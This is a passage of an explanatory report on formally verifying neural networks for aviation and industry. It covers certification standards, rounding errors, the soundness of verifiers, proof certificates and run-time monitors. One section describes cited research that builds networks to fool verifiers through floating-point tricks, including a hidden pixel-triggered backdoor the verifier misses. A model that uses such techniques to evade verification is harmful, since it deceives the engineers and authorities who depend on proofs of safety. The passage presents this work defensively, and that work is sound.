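Boeing set the network's confidence thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%. Proving robustness near every correctly classified picture would not have reduced either rate, so the rest of the aircraft has to tolerate a detector that is often wrong.

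### Where testing takes over

In *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, Khedher, Awadid and colleagues at the French research institute IRT SystemX and the French atomic energy commission CEA recommend that companies begin with formal verification. If the network is too complex or has too many inputs for this, they should test it with adversarial attacks, which search for small input changes that produce a wrong answer. If an attack succeeds, the developers should strengthen the network, for example by training it on such inputs.

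One example is a neural network that detects malicious traffic on a computer network. An attacker can alter the traffic slightly until the detector classifies it as harmless. Testing on ordinary traffic would not reveal this weakness, because the attacker looks for rare inputs. Testing with adversarial attacks also searches for such inputs, so it is much stronger than random sampling.

Airbus used the same kind of search to save time. It ran the search first, then sent every point left open to a method that could prove the property. In the IRT SystemX and CEA procedure, the search replaces the proof, so its failure to find a counterexample is the final result. The Airbus results are somewhat reassuring, because the later steps proved that no counterexamples existed at the 558 and 552 points where the search found none. But Airbus could prove this only because its networks were small enough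 for exact verification. For the networks that need the fallback, nobody can check how many counterexamples the search has missed.

Retraining a network to strengthen it changes its weights, so any earlier proof no longer applies and the new network has to go through the procedure again.

### From a safety requirement to a property

CERN is at an earlier stage than Boeing or Airbus. Its engineers have verified selected properties of the cooling-tower network and have begun work on the network for radiation monitors. Fink and colleagues also report an ongoing robustness study of a network that aligns crystal collimators, devices that remove stray particles from the beam of the Large Hadron Collider.

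Fink and colleagues devote much of their review to how engineers arrive at a property in the first place. They describe a workflow that recent standards recommend:

1. A functional safety engineer derives a general safety requirement from a risk analysis.
2. A control engineer turns it into a concrete specification, such as a range in which the temperature must stay.
3. An expert in formal methods translates the specification into a logical formula or equations that a verification tool accepts.

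The three people often have to repeat these steps because they use different vocabularies. A control engineer thinks in terms of stability and convergence, while a verifier needs sets of inputs and outputs or a formula about sequences of states. At CERN, the long-term aim is a tool that a safety or control engineer could use without the verifier. NASA and the European Space Agency have built such tools for other systems.

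This workflow might have exposed the problem with the Airbus and elevator tolerances, because someone would have had to explain which danger each limit (5%, or twice the input change) prevents. The cooling-tower proofs also don't establish the original requirement, because they cover fan speeds rather than the temperature.

### What the certification documents say about proof

In certification, an authority decides from the developer's evidence whether a product is safe enough to use. In aviation, developers of conventional software trace each part of the code to a requirement. The committee slides for SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from a US and a European standards body, explain why this fails for a trained network. A training program produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace that design to the functions the engineers wanted. Proving a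 property of the network could close part of this gap by tying the network as a whole to a requirement, even though no single weight corresponds to one.

Developers can already use proofs to help certify conventional software. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, lets them replace some tests with proofs but does not require them to. Khedher and colleagues therefore overstate the role of formal methods in aviation when they write that safety standards mandate them for critical software such as avionics.

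For neural networks, the main documents are EASA's guidance and proposed rules, the ForMuLA report by EASA and Collins Aerospace, the draft ARP6983 / ED-324, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, is relevant mainly because of what it omits. According to their publishers' and users' descriptions, none of these documents requires formal proof.

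| Document | Status in late 2026 | Role of formal proof | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Issue 2 published in 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 | Accepted as possible evidence | Component, linked to the system's safety assessment |
| EASA rules on trustworthy AI | Proposed in November 2025 | No prescribed tools or methods | Intended for whole aviation domains |
| ForMuLA | Report published in 2023 | Demonstrated on an industrial network | Component |
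| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, with publication targets in 2026 | Not mentioned in the committee's slides | Component, within the system's safety process |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | The subject of the standard, recommended for high-risk systems | Network |
| IEC 61511 | In force | None, because it does not consider neural networks | Safety system of a plant |

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

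In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that developers have to show that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain (the conditions they designed it for). The listed evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness testing, monitoring in operation, and checks that the data are representative, but not formal proof. The effort should match the safety risk and how far people rely on the system.

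EASA's more detailed guidance does allow for formal methods. Ducoffe and colleagues cite the agency's first guidance on machine learning among the documents that advocate these methods as a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a product meets a requirement. Developers could use these methods during training and to verify the finished model that will run in service. Local stability, which Ducoffe and colleagues checked, is one of the robustness properties on EASA's list.

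In the ForMuLA report, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to the remaining-life estimator as an example of how proofs might contribute to learning assurance, EASA's term for evidence about how developers collected the data, trained the network and checked the result. The demonstration covers one component and creates no obligation for other developers.

Developers still largely decide how to obtain the evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), published by the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA sets objectives but no regulatory guidelines name the tools or methods to meet them. It also finds little guidance on translating assumptions about the operation of the whole system into requirements for the learned part. A contract between a perception network and a controller does this kind of translation, so it might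 suit EASA's framework well.

EASA wants evidence for the whole declared operational domain, which is a further difficulty for the proofs in the industrial cases. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles a finite number of points and cannot prove stability over a continuous domain. As with the remaining-life estimator, a developer would also have to argue from data that the points represent the domain. The EASA-funded MLEAP project studied how to assess whether data are complete and representative and whether a model generalises beyond them.

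The guidance sorts systems into levels by how much they leave to people. At Level 1, AI supports a person's analysis or decision. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. The stress and remaining-life estimators would probably fall under Level 1, because planners decide how to act on the estimates. A landing monitor that makes the aircraft abandon its approach would be at least Level 2.

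EASA also proposes that a software tool used on the ground by an approved organisation may need no formal approval if someone independently verifies every output. Under the same proposal, a tool whose output people rely on in a safety-related task should have approval at a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a stress estimator that only suggests extra inspections would need much less evidence than one that lets an airline postpone inspections.

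In June 2026, EASA released the proposed third issue of its guidance, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). It was open for public comment until 12 August. EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for individual areas of aviation.

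### The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard

ARP6983 / ED-324 is meant to become the detailed engineering standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management. The first version covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change once in service. A later version is planned to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The draft also limits which functions a network may perform. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A to E, where A means that a failure could be catastrophic and E that it would have no effect on safety. Developers may use the standard only up to level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Engineers determine a function's level from the hazard analysis, not from the strength of the evidence, so a complete proof about a network would not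 by itself qualify it for a level A function under this version.

The standard applies to a machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. This is more than most verifiers analyse. For the elevator detector, the constituent would include the program that condenses each journey into 187 numbers, so a proof that starts from those numbers would cover only part of it. One remedy is to add the preprocessing to the network as extra layers, provided the verifier supports its functions.

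The committee describes its approach as performance-based. Engineers set thresholds for performance and acceptable errors at the system level, then show that the constituent meets them. The committee's slides do not mention formal proof. An error rate measured on test data fits this approach better than a proof that holds for every input. However, a proof could support a claim about the largest possible error in a given range.

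A first ballot on the draft standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee presented the seventh draft that August and aimed to publish in June 2026, but the web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, gave a target of 31 December 2026. Until the standard is final, developers have to agree with the authority case by case on what evidence it will accept.

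### Standards outside aviation

ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals with formal methods most directly, setting out a methodology for using them to assess the robustness of neural networks. Fink and colleagues group it with two other documents that recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI. Such a recommendation gives engineers a recognised procedure to cite, but it becomes binding only if a law, an authority or a customer requires it. Robustness is a property of the network, so following ISO/IEC 24029-2 does not show that the machine around the network is safe.

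In the process industry, IEC 61511 governs safety instrumented systems, which shut a plant down or bring it to a safe state when something goes wrong. According to Fink and colleagues, the current version does not consider neural networks for this purpose, so it provides no procedure in which a proof about a network could be used. A plant operator can still use a network for ordinary control, such as setting the fan speed of a cooling tower, and have a conventional safety system enforce the 60°C temperature limit. A proof about the network then helps the plant run reliably, but the plant's safety depends on the conventional system.

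## What can still go wrong after a proof

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical model of the system. In the model, the network computes with exact real numbers, every input lies in a stated set and, in a closed loop, the machine follows known equations. In the real system, the processor rounds its results, inputs may fall outside that set, and the software changes whenever its developers update it. The verifier may also have bugs, so its answer may be wrong even for the model.

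### Rounding

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point. Neural networks often run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits (about seven decimal ones), and the processor rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits,

(2⁵⁴ − 2⁵⁴) + 1 = 1, but (2⁵⁴ + 1) − 2⁵⁴ = 0

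because the nearest number to 2⁵⁴ + 1 that the format can store is 2⁵⁴.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break small image classifiers that the complete verifier MIPVerify had reported as robust. They left the networks unchanged and searched for pictures in three steps:

1. Darken a test picture until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth or less would change the answer.
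2. Use MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong class.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the network, running on a real processor, chooses a wrong class.

One experiment looked for misclassified images within ranges that MIPVerify had verified as free of them. It used 64 images and five implementations of convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and 32 of those used the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors.

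Jia and Rinard chose images with almost no margin, so these figures do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary input. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones.

This protection disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose predicted class depends on whether one neuron exceeds 10⁻⁷. In exact arithmetic the neuron is always zero, so the verifier CROWN reported the network as robust, but rounding errors pushed the neuron over the threshold in all five implementations.

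*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network designed to have a much larger error. One of its neurons computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the solver inside MIPVerify may add in another order and get 0. If it gets 0, the verifier concludes that every input belongs to the same class. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with each of three solvers for all 8,500 combinations of settings tested, with ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰.

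An inspector would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers, which reduces the average weight needed to about 6.5 or 2.1. The attack still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of these networks. Zombori and colleagues also used the construction to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers the backdoor, and the verifier does not detect it. Adding a very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, probably because the two large numbers no longer cancel exactly, but the researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

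A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly can still give a wrong result for the deployed network. The order of additions, and therefore the rounding, varies between processors and software libraries. A malicious developer can use this to build a network that behaves as proved on most systems but swaps its two classes on one of them. Verifiers based on bound propagation are also vulnerable if they analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic.

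### Proofs that allow for rounding

The simplest precaution is to prove a little more than necessary, for example to verify changes of up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the verifier's error may be larger than the margin. A generous margin probably removes most of the risk for a network that an engineer trained in-house, but it is much weaker protection against a network from an untrusted supplier.

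A sound verifier can instead round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and widen its limits by the largest rounding error the deployed network could make. For a sum of n products t₁, …, tₙ, a standard bound on that error, valid for any order of addition, is approximately

n × u × (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|)

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in single precision. With 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. The actual error is usually far smaller, but the verifier has to allow for the worst case at every layer.

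The formula covers only programs that compute the sum of those products. Winograd convolution computes different intermediate products, so it needs its own analysis. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of sound verifiers should state which implementations their results apply to. PyRAT maintains floating-point soundness, according to its developers' description, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. According to Zombori and colleagues, nnenum's developers deliberately gave up this guarantee for speed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point soundness for certificates that rely on a bound on how fast a network's output can change.

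Quantisation, which restricts weights and neuron values to a coarse grid, can remove rounding errors completely. If all neuron values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If no implementation's error in the sum exceeds E, and s₀s₁ > 2E, the computed sum is closer to the exact one than to any other multiple, so rounding it to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. Every implementation then gives the same output, and the verifier can analyse that exact calculation. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/64, the spacing is 1/4,096 and the method corrects errors of up to about 0.00012.

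The grid makes the network's function jump between values, which can make it harder to bound, as with the competition's traffic-sign classifiers.

### Counterexamples at the boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is real. For example, a network that computes the absolute value of x, with x between −1 and 1, satisfies the property that its output never exceeds 1. But if a judge lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, x = 1.0001 gives an output of 1.0001 and counts as a counterexample.

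Earlier editions of the competition allowed such a tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that it changes the problem, so that one tool could prove the original property while another broke the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers therefore checked every submitted input against its original limits with no tolerance. They then ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing networks, and treated the result as follows:

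| Submitted input | Output in the organisers' run | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside its limits, however slightly | Any | Not a valid counterexample |
| Within its limits | Forbidden | Correct, and any tool that claimed a proof is wrong |
| Within its limits | Misses the forbidden outputs by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for tools that claimed a proof |

The allowance of 0.0001 exists because a real counterexample can produce slightly different outputs in the verifier and in ONNX Runtime. It also means that two contradictory answers can both earn full points. In the absolute-value example, x = 0.99995 is a valid input whose output misses the forbidden range by 0.00005. A tool that submits this input as a counterexample gets 10 points even though the property is true, and a tool that proves the property also gets 10.

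Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. Fixing the software version makes the verdict reproducible, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a different version or processor could give another answer for the same input. Either way, a violation this close to the limit shows an engineer that the property has almost no margin in practice.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The competition organisers usually do not know the true answer to a query. If the tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. If none does, the organisers treat the property as true, as *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) points out. ACT's perfect score on the vision transformers remains doubtful for this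 reason.

Troxell and colleagues avoid the problem by constructing networks for which they can prove the answer without a verifier. In one construction, the first layers compute

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b)

for each input x. Both ReLUs are zero whenever x lies between a and b, so the result is always t. The whole input box shrinks to a single point, and however large the remaining layers are, running them once gives the output for every input in the box.

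One study tested five verifiers on 225 queries of nine kinds, all about robust networks, with a limit of ten minutes per query. α,β-CROWN answered 193 correctly and nnenum 105. Some other queries timed out or used network types that a tool does not support. But several verifiers also reported violations that do not exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the allowed change to the input was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest input that the network gets wrong.

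Troxell and colleagues compute that exact distance with an optimisation solver that is also subject to rounding, so these labels are less certain than those from the shrinking box. However, an error of 0.1% would be large for an ordinary network.

Troxell and colleagues also made properties false by increasing the allowed change beyond the exact distance. One popular verifier still reported some of these properties as proved because of a bug in how it handled output conditions joined by "or". Robustness properties commonly have this form, since a counterexample is an input for which class 2 or class 3 or any other wrong class scores higher than the correct one. The developers have since fixed the bug.

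Testing a verifier on a network with a known counterexample works best if the counterexample is hard to find. Otherwise the verifier's initial search may find it and give the correct answer before the faulty part of the program runs. Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples prevent this by using networks with known violations that the usual searches miss. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must be unsound.

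Developers can also look for errors while a verifier is running. The verifier ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the neuron values lie within the limits it has computed. A value outside its limits exposes a bug, but the samples may miss the few inputs for which a limit is wrong. The check also can't detect a mistake in a later step, such as omitting a case in branch and bound.

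### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but when a verifier proves that none exists, it usually outputs only "holds", which engineers have to take on trust. Some verifiers therefore produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much smaller, independent program can check. Marabou's certificate is a tree that contains every case split and, for each final case, a calculation showing that it contains no counterexample.

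For the two-neuron network o = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), branch and bound proved o ≤ 2.5 with three cases, which the checker then verifies. When both neurons are on, o equals 2x₁, and the certificate needs only the multiplier 2 for the input limit x₁ ≤ 1. The checker multiplies the limit by 2 and gets o ≤ 2, which is below the 2.5 bound. When only the first neuron is on, o equals x₁ + x₂, and the checker adds the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 to get o ≤ 2 again. It also confirms that the three cases cover every input. Finding the splits and multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic, which the checker can do with exact fractions.

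Certificates can be very large. If a proof has a million cases and each needs 600 eight-byte numbers, the certificate takes up 4.8 GB. Elboher and colleagues add that developers have to switch off some of a verifier's optimisations while it produces a certificate, which slows the verifier down.

Their 2025 method is meant to shorten the certificate by verifying a smaller network in which CORA has merged neurons. It needs separate proofs of two claims:

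- The abstract network has no counterexample.
- If the abstract network has none, neither does the original.

Marabou can produce the proof of the first claim. The abstract networks have intervals as offsets, which ordinary verifiers do not accept, so the method first translates the query into a standard one. For the second claim, a checker must confirm that the ranges of the merged neurons are correct and that the new offsets account for everything CORA removed. The checker does this with interval arithmetic, layer by layer, and needs no case splits.

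The method saves time by producing certificates only at the end. While refining the abstraction, it can use any fast verifier, including one that cannot produce certificates. Once that verifier reports that the property holds, the method tries to generate both proofs, and refines the abstraction again if either attempt fails. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller certificates because the abstract network has fewer neurons, but they have not reported running the method on any network.

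A certificate protects against errors in the verifier, including rounding errors in its search. But it applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network can still make it violate the property. The certificate also cannot show whether the property in the file is the one the engineers intended.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. For example, a proof about ACAS Xu that covers intruder speeds up to a certain limit does not apply to a faster intruder. A monitor, a program that checks assumptions during operation, can detect such a violation by comparing each input with the range assumed in the proof.

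The system then needs a safe response. In run-time assurance, engineers add a simpler backup controller that they can verify by conventional means, and a switch that transfers control to it when the neural-network component might cause harm. The combination is also called a Simplex design.

The vehicle from the contract example, which must stay within 2 metres of the centreline despite pushes of up to 0.3 metres, shows how this can work. Each command u shifts its offset e by u. Suppose a second sensor, independent of the camera, gives a reading m that is within 0.2 metres of e. The next offset is then within 0.5 metres of m + u. The switch follows this rule:

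- If m + u lies between −1.5 and 1.5, use the network's command.
- Otherwise, use the backup command u = −0.5m.

After an accepted command, the offset is at most 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 metres. After a backup command, it is at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres. The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe range, whatever the network does. For example, the true offset might be 1.9 metres and the second sensor might read 1.8, while the network wrongly estimates −1 and commands a shift of 0.5. Since 1.8 + 0.5 is more than 1.5, the switch uses the backup command of −0.9 instead, and the next offset is between 0.7 and 1.3 metres.

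This proof covers a network of any size because it relies only on the effect of the command. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes the same idea for more complicated machines. While the machine is running, a program computes the set of states the machine could soon reach and checks that set for collisions. The program represents the set as boxes and is designed to finish within a guaranteed time on a small onboard computer.

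One of Johnson's examples is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its monitor computes one reachable set for normal operation and another for degraded operation, such as after a thruster failure, and checks both against obstacles detected by sonar. In a second experiment, the monitor keeps the vehicle inside a permitted area while allowing for errors of 0.025% in its position, speed and heading. These errors are very small, so the result depends on accurate navigation.

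The TaxiNet guard, which rejects doubtful images, cut the modelled probability of an aircraft leaving the taxiway within three steps from 0.9% to 0.4%. After repeated rejections, it stops the run, which is safe only if the aircraft can brake in time and does not block other traffic.

A guard of this kind cannot measure the difference between the estimate and the aircraft's true position. An independent position sensor can reveal that difference, but only if it does not fail under the same conditions as the camera. A range check on a speed reading does not detect a sensor stuck at a plausible value, and no monitor can determine from a single picture whether the error rates measured in testing still apply.

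Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. At ten pictures a second, a false alarm on one picture in a thousand interrupts the system every 100 seconds on average. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces the interruptions but lets more errors through. The monitor must also trigger the switch to the backup controller while that controller can still provably keep the machine safe. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions, the slower aircraft could no longer turn out of the intruder's path in time, so switching controllers at that point would not have helped.

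### After a change

Quantisation, like retraining, changes the weights, so a proof about the original network no longer applies. The bfloat16 number format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.4%, an error 65,536 times as large as in single precision. If the absolute values of a sum's terms add up to 100, rounding the weights alone can shift the result by about 0.4.

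New hardware may add numbers in a different order or use a different convolution method. A software update can make the same changes on existing hardware, and Jia and Rinard measured different outputs from different convolution methods on the same GPU.

Engineers can reuse an old proof after changing a network if they can bound how much the change affects the output. Suppose they have proved that, for all allowed inputs, the output of the old network f never exceeds c − d and the output of the new network f′ never differs from that of f by more than d. Then the output of f′ never exceeds c on those inputs.

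Suppose retraining the two-neuron network changes only the four first-layer weights, each by at most 0.05. Each hidden neuron's value then changes by at most 0.1 and the output by at most 0.2. The old proof showed that o ≤ 2, so the new output is at most 2.2 and the property o ≤ 2.5 still holds. This conclusion depends on the proven limit of 2, so it is worth storing that limit as well as the fact that o ≤ 2.5 holds. The method suits small changes such as mild quantisation. After full retraining, the difference between the two networks is often too large for this method to work, and the computed bound on that difference grows with depth.

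A verifier can also start with the same case splits for the new network and recompute only the bounds. The three cases in the two-neuron proof depend only on whether each neuron is on or off, so they cover every input whatever the weights are. If the new bounds don't prove the property in some cases, the verifier splits those cases further.

A compositional proof limits how much engineers have to repeat:

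| Change | What engineers must prove or test again | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining only the later layers of a network | The property, starting from the ranges at the cut | The proof that the earlier layers stay within those ranges |
| Retraining only the earlier layers | The ranges at the cut | The proof about the later layers, including any templates |
| Replacing a perception network | The tests of its contract | The proof about the controller and the machine |
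| Changing the machine or its conventional controller | The proof that the contract keeps the machine safe | The measured errors of the perception network, if the camera still sees the same kinds of scenes |
| Quantising a network or moving it to new hardware | Every proof about the network that does not already allow for the new rounding | Proofs about the other components |

Retraining usually adjusts all layers, so the first two rows apply only if the developers freeze part of the network. After quantisation, a verifier may still be able to reuse its template boxes. It has to prove each one once more for the changed later layers, and can then use it for many inputs. For perception, repeating the tests may be the most laborious step if the new network will operate in conditions that the existing labelled pictures do not cover.
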